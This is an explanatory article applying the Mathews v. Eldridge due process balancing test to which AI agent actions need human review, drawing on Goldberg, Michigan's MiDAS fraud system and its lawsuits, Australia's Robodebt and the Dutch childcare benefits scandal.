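# Using due process balancing tests to decide which AI agent actions need human review

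## What is a due process balancing test, and what is human review of an AI agent?

A due process balancing test is a method that American courts use to decide how much procedure the government owes a person when it takes something away, such as a job, a license or a monthly benefit. The version in use today comes from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability payments. A court weighs what the person stands to lose, the chance that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that chance, and the burden it would place on the government. The dispute is often over whether a hearing must come before the loss or can come afterwards.

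People who build and run AI agents face a similar problem. Agents can act as well as answer questions, so somebody has to decide which actions a person should review before they take effect.

### Notice, a hearing and a neutral decision-maker

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment puts the same limit on the states. Procedural due process is the part of this guarantee that concerns how the government reaches its decision. According to the Constitution Annotated's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022), part of a legal reference work prepared for Congress, its core is notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal. This means the government has to tell people what it plans to do and why, let them answer, and leave the decision to someone without a stake in it.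 Other protections, such as the right to question witnesses, depend on the case.

The aim is to prevent mistaken deprivations. A state may stop paying a benefit to someone who does not qualify for it, but it must take reasonable care in finding out whether they qualify.

These rules bind governments, not private parties. A company that closes a customer's account may break a contract or a statute, but it does not ordinarily violate the Due Process Clause. The person must also have a protected interest at stake. According to the Constitution Annotated, courts since the 1960s and 1970s have read "property" to include benefits that the law gives someone a reasonable expectation of keeping. In criminal cases, the Supreme Court applies a narrower test of fundamental fairness, so the balancing test applies mainly to civil and administrative matters.

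### A hearing before welfare stops

In the late 1960s, as many as three officials could look at a case before New York City cut off a person's welfare. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first discussed those doubts with the recipient, then recommended termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the city sent the recipient a letter with its reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the record, and could add a written statement. If the senior official also agreed, payments stopped immediately. The recipient could get a full hearing before an independent state officer only afterwards, and anyone who won received the missed payments.

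Twenty recipients challenged the way the state and city ended their aid. Writing for the majority in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, Justice William Brennan (1970) held that recipients must get a hearing before their aid ends. He considered it crucial that welfare paid for food, housing and medical care. If the city ended aid by mistake, an eligible person would have nothing to live on while waiting for the city to correct it, and would find it hard to contest the decision.

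Brennan also explained why a written statement was not enough. Many recipients could not write effectively or pay for help, and someone writing a letter cannot see which points the official cares about. The city also could not rely on the caseworker to present the recipient's side, since the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against them. Recipients therefore needed a chance to speak to the decision maker and to question adverse witnesses. The decision maker could not have taken part in the decision under review, had to rely only on the legal rules and the evidence presented at the hearing, and had to give reasons. Brennan did not require a full trial, or even a complete record.

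The city's main objection was cost. Brennan accepted that some ineligible people would keep receiving money during the hearings and that the state would probably never get it back. He thought the recipient's need outweighed this loss, and added that the state also had an interest in not cutting off people who qualified.

Justice Hugo Black, one of three dissenters, objected that the majority's weighing did not show how the next case would come out. He also predicted that if governments could not remove people from the rolls quickly, they would investigate applicants exhaustively before admitting them, and needy people would wait longer for their first payment.

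### A hearing after disability benefits stop

George Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability benefits in 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. Doctors later found that he also had diabetes. In March 1972 he filled in a questionnaire from the state agency that monitored his condition and reported no improvement. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded his disability had ended. It gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to show he was disabled. The agency did not change its conclusion, and the Social Security Administration told him that payments would end after July.

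He still had several stages of appeal. He could ask the state agency to reconsider the case, and after that he could have a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who decides cases within the agency. If he won, he would receive back pay. Eldridge went to court instead and argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. Two lower courts agreed with him. The Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to two, with Justice John Paul Stevens not taking part.

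Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion set out three factors, in this order:

1. The private interest that the government's action will affect.
2. The risk of erroneous deprivation under the procedures in use, and the probable value, if any, of additional or substitute safeguards.
3. The government interest, including the function involved and the financial and administrative burden of the extra procedure.

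Powell reasoned that Eldridge's private interest was in the income he would lose while waiting for a decision, since he would get his money back if he won. More than a year passed between the cut-off and a decision after a hearing. Powell conceded that the hardship could be significant, particularly as a person too disabled to work could hardly take a temporary job. But eligibility for disability insurance does not depend on need. A worker who lost it might have savings or a spouse's earnings, and could turn to food stamps or local welfare if the family became poor enough. Powell therefore considered the likely harm smaller than in *Goldberg*.

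Powell also thought the risk of error was lower than in welfare cases. A welfare decision could depend on whether an official believed a witness, whereas a disability decision usually depended on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing. Eldridge's representative could see the whole file, and Eldridge knew the agency's reasons before it made the decision final. Powell thought an oral hearing would add little in most cases, and the Supreme Court judged the procedure by how it worked in those cases, not in the rare exceptions.

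The two sides in *Mathews v. Eldridge* disagreed sharply about how often the agency's decisions were wrong. The reversal rate was 58.6 percent or 3.3 percent, depending largely on the denominator. According to the 1975 Supreme Court argument transcript, about 1,100 workers in one year won their benefits back at a hearing. They made up well over half of the people who had a hearing, but only about 3 percent of those whose benefits the agency had ended. Neither figure gives the true error rate, because some 25,000 people accepted the first decision and the record did not show how many of them had recovered or gone back to work. Justice Powell treated the statistics as relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal.

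On the government's interest, Powell wrote that no one could predict the number of additional hearings, but he expected recipients to pursue one in most cases if full payments continued until the hearing. The government would pay for more hearings and for benefits to people found ineligible, and would recover little of that money. Some of the cost might fall on other, deserving claimants. Powell wrote that expense alone could not decide the question, but he gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who ran the program.

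Robert Bork, who argued the government's case as Solicitor General, had gone further, calling the question a cost-benefit judgment and putting the whole balance into dollars. The workers who won at hearings had gone without roughly $2 million but later got it back, so he counted their loss as 8 percent interest on that money, or about $163,000. Hearings before termination would cost the government about $20 million a year, a ratio of 122 to 1. Powell did not adopt the figure, and noted that the parties' cost estimates varied widely.

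Bork's calculation works only if interest on a late payment fairly compensates for a year without income, and Eldridge's own case suggests it may not. His lawyer, Donald Earls, told the justices that the family had lost its home and furniture and that Eldridge and his children were sleeping in one bed. When pressed on whether the benefits would have saved the house, Earls first appeared to say no and then said yes. He also said that the government had stopped Eldridge's benefits twice before and that Eldridge had won them back both times at an oral hearing. Earls said Eldridge had asked for reconsideration before suing, but Powell wrote in the majority opinion that he had not. Brennan, dissenting with Justice Thurgood Marshall, cited the foreclosure and called it speculative to assume that losing disability benefits would do only limited harm.

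Congress later went beyond the constitutional minimum set by the ruling. The Social Security Administration (2010) explains that Congress passed a law to spare people financial hardship during these appeals. The law covered disability insurance decisions made after January 11, 1983, and became permanent in 1990. Under the current regulation, the Social Security Administration's *Continued benefits pending appeal of a medical cessation determination*, a person who appeals may choose to keep receiving benefits through reconsideration and the hearing. This gives a worker in Eldridge's position what he asked for, but as a statutory right rather than a constitutional one.

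Courts can also require some procedure before the government acts and the rest afterwards. According to the Constitution Annotated, before a government employer dismisses an employee who has a protected interest in the job, it must give the employee notice and some chance to respond, with a full hearing after the dismissal.

### What an AI agent does, and when a person looks

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, which are connections to things outside the system, such as an email account, a database of case records or a payment system. While a chatbot might explain why a benefit claim looks doubtful and leave a caseworker to decide what to do, an agent with access to the payment system can stop the payment itself. Each step an agent takes through a tool, such as sending a message, changing a record or stopping a payment, is one action.

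Suppose a state benefits office lets an AI agent remind people that a form is due, pause a monthly payment when records suggest that the recipient no longer qualifies, and collect debts, for instance by seizing a tax refund to recover benefits the office believes it overpaid.

A person can review an agent's action before or after it takes effect. With prior review, the agent recommends pausing a payment, a caseworker reads the file, and the money keeps coming unless the caseworker approves the pause. With later review, the agent pauses the payment immediately, and a person examines the decision when the recipient appeals or an auditor picks the case. The office could also assign no reviewer, in which case the recipient might still complain, but nobody would have the job of checking the decision.

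Making a caseworker approve every reminder would be hard to justify, because most wrong reminders are a nuisance and the reviews would take staff time from other work. Debt collection is a stronger candidate for prior review, since a mistake takes money the person may already be counting on, and they may have to discover the error and contest it to get the money back. The pause falls somewhere between, and resembles the dispute in *Goldberg* and *Mathews*. Back pay can replace the missed money, but the person may have lost their apartment by then. This ordering is rough, since a reminder with the wrong deadline could cause someone to lose a benefit.

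Prior review is not the same as a hearing. New York had officials review files before it stopped welfare payments, and it still lost because recipients could not speak to the official who decided. When a caseworker approves an agent's proposals from a screen, the affected person may have no more of a voice than those recipients did. *Mathews* is also weaker support for acting first and checking later than it may appear. Before his payments stopped, Eldridge had received a questionnaire, a tentative decision with reasons and an invitation to send evidence. An agent that pauses a payment without warning gives the recipient much less.

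The two settings also differ. A court applying the test usually rules on a procedure for a whole class of cases, while a designer can send one pause to a caseworker and let another go through, depending on how likely each is to be wrong. A private company can use the same reasoning without any constitutional duty to do so. Much of the experience with automated decisions comes from software that applies rules people wrote in advance, such as Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, and its lessons may not fully apply to AI agents.

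Courts use the balancing test to decide how much procedure is enough. A designer can use it to decide which of an agent's actions must wait for human review, but only if someone can estimate the factors it weighs: the harm a wrong action would do, the chance that the agent is wrong, the share of its errors a reviewer would catch, and the cost of the reviewer's time.

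## What went wrong when benefits agencies automated fraud findings and debt collection?

Governments have already given software some of the powers that the benefits office in the example was considering. The best-documented case is that of Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which ran a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS could record that a person had committed fraud, impose a penalty and start collecting the money without any employee looking at the case.

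Michigan's unemployment agency had reasons to want stricter enforcement. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, a University of Michigan case summary by Carr, reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession, and that the state auditor found it may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency also cut the staff who might have caught mistakes. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law review article on fraud detection in public benefits, reports that when the agency adopted the $47 million system, it laid off a third of its employees, including nearly the entire fraud investigation unit.

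### From a wage discrepancy to a seized tax refund

*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the fullest account of how MiDAS worked. Five people whom the agency had accused of fraud brought the lawsuit. The software first looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and the benefits people had claimed. People claimed benefits by the week, but some employers reported wages only by the quarter, so the agency spread the quarterly total evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging shows her earning $600 a week for the whole quarter, so she appears to have worked in weeks when she truthfully reported no earnings.

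MiDAS then issued a questionnaire. People had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper. If no answer arrived in time, the software recorded that the person had knowingly misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even when the person had indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to assess intent. The agency's redesigned questionnaire no longer stated the facts behind the accusation or warned that failing to answer would lead to a fraud finding.

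The software usually made its findings at night and then generated two notices with the same title and form number. The first explained why the agency believed it had overpaid the person, and the second stated that the person had misled the agency. Neither explained why the agency thought the person had misled it on purpose. In an attached list, the agency demanded the benefits back plus a penalty, which was twice the overpayment if it was under $500 and four times the overpayment otherwise. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* gives the example of a person who had received $10,000 and owed $50,000 plus interest. Kohl, a law professor who has represented people accused under MiDAS, writes that this 400 percent penalty was by far the highest in the country. Michigan's legislature later cut it to 100 percent.

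People had 30 days to appeal, and could appeal later if they had good cause, but the notices omitted this exception. After 30 days without an appeal, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. If the person did not pay, it arranged for the federal and state tax authorities to intercept their refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished the person's wages, requiring their employer to hand over part of each paycheck. Recovering benefits already paid, by any of these methods, is called a clawback.

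Many of the accused had stopped claiming benefits long before and had little reason to watch for the agency's messages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in the federal lawsuit, collected benefits in the first half of 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account, but she did not respond. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits, plus a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits.

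The agency treated a former claimant's failure to read its messages as proof of fraud. Gilman writes that the agency sent no emails telling people to check their accounts, but relies on an earlier court opinion that summarized the plaintiffs' allegations, and the evidence in Cahoo's case contradicts this as a general claim.

Mailed notices could also fail to reach people. The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires and fraud notices to an address where she no longer lived, and between May 2014 and July 2016 it collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. During that time, several of its letters came back as undeliverable. Mendyk conceded that she should have updated her address and that she had misreported her wages, but said it was a mistake. She later signed a settlement admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70. These admissions complicate any claim that she was innocent,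 but her case shows that the agency could keep collecting from someone while its own returned mail suggested she might not know why.

Four of the plaintiffs lost money only months or years after the notices, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), so the agency had time to catch mistakes first, but it had not given its collections staff that job. Debra Singleton, who ran the collections unit, testified that she had no power to stop collection proceedings, according to *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2021). When people called her unit with questions about a fraud finding or an appeal, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

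### Which cases the 93 percent error figure covers

Published estimates of how many people MiDAS wrongly accused range from about 20,000 to more than 40,000, and accounts often add that it was wrong 93 percent of the time. These figures come from different stages of the state's review, and some writers have combined them in ways the review does not support.

The 93 percent figure dates from late 2016. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had re-examined some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. The state had reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer alone had handled the cases with the 93 percent error rate. This review is probably the source of the 20,000 figure, which counts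 cases, although many accounts present it as a number of people.

In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it was reviewing roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. The 40,000 included people whose fraud findings the agency later confirmed, so it cannot be the number of people falsely accused.

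The agency published its final results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). By then the review had grown to 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. The agency reported separate reversal rates for findings the computer made alone and for cases the computer started and then referred to an investigator.

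| Stage of the review | Cases reviewed | Share of fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016, computer-only cases | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, cases with some staff involvement (interim) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, computer-only cases | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, cases referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| August 2017, both groups together | 62,784 | about 70% |

The best estimate of the error rate is therefore 85 percent for computer-only findings and about 70 percent for all unappealed findings, or roughly 44,000 cases. Kohl applies the 93 percent rate to more than 60,000 findings, which would give about 12,000 more errors than the state found. Carr and Gilman both cite the 93 percent rate alongside the figure of 40,000 people without separating the two groups of cases. If the 22,427 cases from the first review all belong to the later group of 40,195, the agency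 reversed about 74 percent of the computer-only findings it examined afterwards, and the first batch would have had an unusually high error rate even for this system.

A similar figure, 92 percent, comes from appeals. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that only 8 percent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. People who appeal may have stronger cases than people who do not, the same problem that divided the two sides over reversal rates in *Mathews*. Michigan's later review is more useful here because the agency went back to cases that nobody had appealed.

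The reversal rate still does not show how many people had received the correct benefits. The agency said in August 2017 that in most of the reversed cases, it had paid people money they were not entitled to, but they had not intended to commit fraud. Those people might fairly owe the overpayment, but not a penalty of up to four times as much. The agency also reversed some findings because it could no longer prove them. Where it had relied on averaged wages, it cancelled the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers did not cooperate. Some of the people it cleared this way may have worked while claiming benefits.

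In both situations the agency imposed a penalty for fraud without adequate evidence of fraud. That is the relevant error for deciding which actions need prior review, because the accusation and the penalty did much of the harm. An ordinary overpayment letter would have affected a much smaller private interest.

### Whether a human reviewer would have helped

The error rate was 85 percent for automated decisions alone and 44 percent for cases sent to an investigator. That gap might seem to measure what human review adds, or the value of a safeguard under the due process balancing test.

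The comparison cannot support that conclusion because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and the cases it referred may already have differed from the rest. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency described them as cases that later involved staff and contact with the claimant, so they may have had better evidence from the start. The records of who had decided a case could also be unclear. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Mendyk, but the file showed the word "batch", which indicates an automatic step, beside status changes made within seconds of one another between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

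A 44 percent reversal rate is also very high for a process that involved people. Part of the explanation is that staff could use the same logic trees as the software, the branching rules that turned an unanswered questionnaire into a finding of fraud. Interim results from May 2017 point to another shared rule, averaging a person's wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Of the findings with staff involvement that the agency had reversed by then, 72 percent had relied on this averaging, and new information from the claimant explained another 15 percent. An employee who followed the agency's policy correctly would have approved many of the findings that the agency later had to cancel.

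CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that an examiner review them, but the agency chose automatic decisions. CSG's version might not have protected claimants much, because an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, which would have made agreeing easier. CSG also developed the averaging policy and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh on claimants.

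Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against using the logic trees for fraud because a finding should rest on substantial evidence. The agency did not follow his advice, and the court could not tell which director had received it. The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a Labor Department official wrote to her that the agency had to complete an investigation and give the person a chance to respond before each fraud finding. The director replied that the agency had read the regulations and found no such limit on automation.

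Changing how the agency handled unanswered questionnaires would probably have prevented more of the harm than adding a reviewer who applied the existing rules. The agency could have followed up by letter or phone when someone didn't reply, and required some evidence of intent before imposing the penalty. A reviewer would then have had something to assess. These steps would have taken staff time, and some people who had committed fraud would have escaped a penalty by not replying. But the agency could still have asked them to repay the overpayment, which didn't require proof of fraud.

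Michigan's program weakened the usual pressure to correct errors because the state could gain money from a wrong finding, at least until the person contested it. Michigan Public reported that the fund holding penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. In *Mathews*, Justice Powell counted the cost of wrongly continued benefits as part of the government interest. A designer who also counts collected penalties as a benefit of fast action would have the same problem as Michigan, because some of that money belongs to people who were wrongly penalized.

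The refunds came late and varied widely in what they covered. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that the state had reversed about 44,000 cases and set out to refund $20.8 million. Two years later, the state was asking the public to help it find roughly 500 people it still owed money, according to its notice *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). Gilman adds that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

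Some losses were harder to repair. Carr lists wage garnishments, repossessed cars, foreclosures and failed credit checks, and writes that some people lost their housing. The extent of the damage is uncertain. Gilman writes in one passage that more than a thousand people declared bankruptcy and in another that over 11,000 did, and neither figure can be used to tell how many would have avoided bankruptcy without the fraud finding.

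A class action settlement provided a further $20 million in compensation and received final approval from a state court in January 2024. Only about 3,000 people belonged to the class, according to Carr. The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) explains that the class was so small because the state's highest court had limited the case to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after March 9, 2015. Someone whose refund the agency seized in 2014 could have suffered the same error but received nothing from this settlement.

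### Debts that were still under appeal

In December 2014, the agency claimed that Grant Bauserman, after whom the class action is named, owed $19,910. He protested within the deadline, as the agency's notices asked. The state's hearing office received his protest and sent it back to the agency. In June 2015, before anyone had resolved it, the agency intercepted his tax refund. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency later concluded that he had been eligible all along, cancelled the finding in September and returned his money.

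Better notice would not have helped Bauserman, since he had received the notice and answered it. He needed the agency to stop collecting until it had decided his protest. The agency promised to do that in a 2017 federal settlement. It also agreed to have trained staff review potential fraud cases and to send notices by mail as well as email, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

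The promise failed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan paid unemployment benefits under expanded criteria that did not comply with federal guidelines, then asked 648,000 people to prove their eligibility again. Many no longer qualified and were told to repay the money, though the overpayments were not their fault. About 350,000 people eventually received waivers cancelling their debts. The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group that has criticized the collections, writes that the agency moved to collect from many of the others while their appeals were still open. The agency's software could not distinguish final debts from those under appeal.

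This failure differed from the one in MiDAS because the software only had to check whether an appeal existed, not judge whether a person had lied or owed the money. Either the agency did not have that information in usable form or the collection process did not use it. Claim Depot's *State of Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency $55M Settlement for Improper Collection Claims* reports that the class in the resulting lawsuit, *Saunders v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, also included people whose appeals the agency had never processed or had later deleted. Even a correct check of the database could have missed those appeals.

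A state judge halted collections in 2022 and approved a $55 million settlement in May 2025. The settlement covers more than 23,000 workers, the agency reported in *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). According to Legal Reader, about $34 million remained for 23,212 people after legal fees and other costs. That averages roughly $1,400 each. The state did not admit responsibility, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *Approval of $55M Michigan class-action lawsuit involving unemployment payments delayed a month*. Under the agreement, the agency will not collect until a person has exhausted the right to appeal and had a chance to request a waiver for financial hardship, an agency error or a wage reporting error.

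The new arrangement had problems within months. In September 2025 the agency sent letters to more than 350,000 people and resumed collections, seeking $2.7 billion. The Michigan League for Public Policy reported that some letters went to people who had won their appeals years earlier. The agency's waiver form covered only financial hardship, and the agency told staff they could not review requests based on agency error or incorrect wages until new software arrived in the summer of 2026. Debt notices had also disappeared from people's online accounts during the court-ordered pause, so some people thought the debts were gone. The agency's director, Jason Palmer, said state law required the agency to seek repayment and protect the fund that pays future benefits.

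If the agency had recorded appeals reliably, an automatic hold on any debt under appeal would have protected most of the people in *Saunders* at very little cost per case. Having an employee review every debt before collection would have cost far more, and the employee would still have needed reliable appeal records. To prevent the errors in the autumn 2025 letters, the agency also needed to check for appeals that people had already won and to have a waiver process that worked before collection began.

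### Australia's unlawful average and the Netherlands' flagged files

Gilman finds striking similarities among the failures in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands. People in all three places had to disprove accusations they could barely understand, but the safeguards that might have protected them were quite different.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used averaging on a larger scale. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's two-week payment periods, and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. If the person could not explain the difference, the government could demand repayment based on the average. But the law tied the benefit to actual income in each period. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could have reported everything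 correctly and still appear to owe money.

The government conceded in a 2019 Federal Court case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, that an average alone could not establish such a debt. By then it had asserted at least A$1.7 billion in invalid debts against about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million, according to Justice Bernard Murphy's 2021 ruling in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. That ruling approved A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

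A caseworker reviewing Robodebt letters one at a time might have noticed that some averages looked implausible. But if the caseworker's instructions allowed an average to count as proof, even a careful review would have led to an unlawful demand. It would have been cheaper and more effective for a lawyer to examine the formula once, before the government used it, and for officials to act on the answer. The royal commission found that lawyers in the department responsible for social security policy had warned about the averaging in 2014. Michigan's staff also relied on averaged wages, a practice the Labor Department later rejected.

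In 2013, the Dutch tax authority adopted an automated system to find fraud in childcare benefits, which help parents pay for day care. Gilman writes that the algorithm associated low income and ethnic minority status with a higher risk of fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an official manually reviewed each application with a high risk score, but the system gave no reason for the score, so the official had to work out why the file was suspicious.

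The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud and demanded that they repay benefits and pay fines, often amounting to thousands of euros. Gilman writes that parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out what evidence was missing from their applications, and that they faced long delays when they challenged the decisions. Most accusations resulted from administrative mistakes or discriminatory targeting. Authorities took more than 1,600 children into foster care, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. According to Gilman, victims were promised up to 30,000 euros each, but payment has been delayed.

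The process already had a human reviewer, so adding one could not have fixed it. An official who could see the reason for a score might have rejected some files, particularly if the reason was the applicant's nationality. The official would also have needed permission to treat small mistakes leniently. Until 2019, Dutch authorities and courts read the law to require parents to repay a full year's benefit if they had failed to pay part of their own share of the childcare costs. An official could therefore check a file carefully, find a minor shortfall and still ruin a family. Telling parents what was missing would have helped those with incomplete paperwork, but only a more proportionate rule could have protected those who had made a minor mistake.

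Parliamentary investigators criticized what they called a basic attitude of mistrust, based on the assumption that 80 percent of recipients were fraudsters. An official who believes this has little reason to question a high risk score. How often reviewers reject a machine's proposals therefore depends partly on what their employer has told them to expect.

### How these systems differ from AI agents

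None of these systems was an AI agent in the modern sense. MiDAS followed branching rules that agency staff had written, and the federal judge in Cahoo's case called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." Robodebt applied a simple formula. The Dutch system came closer to modern machine learning because it calculated a risk score from many characteristics of an application, but it only selected files for officials and did not use tools to handle a whole case.

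The difference affects how errors spread and how people find them. An error in a fixed rule affects everyone in the same position, and an expert can find it by reading the rule. Anyone who read the MiDAS logic trees could have seen that an unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of intent. Correcting that one branch would have changed thousands of outcomes.

An AI agent built on a language model could read the explanation a claimant typed into a questionnaire. MiDAS could not use these explanations to judge intent. The agent might also notice that a letter had come back undelivered, or ask an employer for weekly wages. But it might treat two similar explanations differently, and an agency could not predict from a written rule which one it would accept. The agency could infer almost nothing about the agent's error rate from Michigan's reversal rates. It would have to test the agent on many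 cases, and the results might not hold after a change to the model or its instructions.

The lessons about the surrounding process apply more directly because they do not depend on how the software reaches a decision. An agent that could use a collections tool but not see the record of appeals could seize Bauserman's refund just as MiDAS did, even if it read every document in his file correctly. An agency that told a much more capable system to treat silence as fraud would get the same result. These problems call for changes to permissions, records and rules before anyone calculates which of the remaining actions justify a reviewer's time.

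## How have courts applied the test to automated decisions?

The main American rulings on due process and automated decisions come from lawsuits over public benefits and public jobs, and many are preliminary. When a government asks a court to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would be a violation. At a later stage, summary judgment, the plaintiff must point to evidence. In the federal case that Patti Jo Cahoo and others brought over Michigan's MiDAS system, the due process claim survived an appeal at the first stage but failed in the same appeals court at the second, largely because the evidence showed that the plaintiffs had lost their money later than they had alleged.

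### The first Cahoo appeal

In the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), Judge Eric Clay applied the three *Mathews* factors in one short paragraph. The plaintiffs had a significant private interest in their wages, tax refunds and eligibility for benefits. The risk of erroneous deprivation was "profound", because the plaintiffs alleged that the state auditor had found 93 percent of the fraud findings to be wrong. The government's legitimate interest in saving money and staff time did not excuse it from giving adequate notice.

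Clay did not estimate how many errors better notice or a hearing would have prevented, and he hardly needed to with an alleged error rate that high. The officials' lawyers objected that the dates in the complaint made no sense, since an audit finished in August 2015 could not have covered decisions made in October. Clay accepted the figure anyway, as he had to at that stage of the case. The somewhat lower rate in Michigan's final review would probably not have changed the result.

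The officials also argued that people could appeal a fraud finding. Clay answered that the plaintiffs alleged most people learned of the finding only after the time to appeal had run out. Clay also pointed to their allegation that the agency ended a person's right to benefits as soon as MiDAS found fraud. A remedy after the loss is not enough by itself when the loss results from an established state procedure, because an agency that programs a computer to end benefits can also plan a hearing beforehand. The law treats a "random and unauthorized" act by an official differently. If a clerk breaks the rules and takes someone's property, the state could not have scheduled a hearing in advance, so a good remedy afterwards may be all it owes.

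An AI agent that follows its instructions would be in much the same position as MiDAS, so the agency could not rely on later review alone. It is less clear whether later review would be enough when an agent does something nobody authorized or expected. Neither side in *Cahoo* called the agency's actions random, so the court had no reason to consider that situation.

Two of the officials' other arguments matter for any agency that delegates decisions to software. They said the system had caused the losses, not them. Clay replied that "MiDAS did not create itself" and that the officials had enforced its findings. The officials also said no earlier case involved a computer like this one. Clay thought accepting this argument would let officials escape liability for unconstitutional conduct by adopting new technology.

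### When the loss happened

In 2023, the Sixth Circuit heard the case again to decide whether two of the agency's managers had qualified immunity. This doctrine protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a constitutional right that was clearly established when they acted. A court can therefore rule for an official without deciding whether the conduct was constitutional. The majority did so here, leaving open whether Michigan's questionnaires and notices satisfied due process.

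The case had also narrowed to four individuals, because the trial judge had declined to let the plaintiffs represent a class. The evidence showed that none of the four had lost benefits they were receiving at the time. The MiDAS fraud accusations against them concerned periods that had already ended, and their losses came only after the agency had sent its notices and the time to protest had passed.

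Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton reasoned that *Goldberg* concerned payments cut off while people were still receiving them, and that the managers could not have learned from any earlier case that these forms and appeals were inadequate for a loss that came so much later. He called the software's finding an internal red flag that took no property from anyone, and wrote that the court would have decided the case the same way if employees had made every finding by hand. Sutton still criticized MiDAS, writing that it made no sense to let a program make findings about a person's intent, even for internal purposes.

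Judge Alice Batchelder disagreed about when the loss occurred. She thought the agency deprived people of property when it issued the fraud determination, because the determination disqualified them from benefits, demanded repayment and imposed the penalty. A person could have sued that day. On that view, the only procedure before the loss was the questionnaire, which did not contain the word "fraud", and every appeal came too late to count as process before the loss. She also noted that Cahoo learned of the debt from her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy, and that Michelle Davison learned of hers when the government took her tax refund.

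Sutton's description of the finding as a red flag fits poorly. A red flag normally prompts someone to look more closely, but an unanswered MiDAS finding became final after 30 days, and nobody had to look at the facts again before collection began. Sutton was right, though, that the four plaintiffs' situation differed from that of a family losing its only income, and qualified immunity required him to find a closely matching precedent.

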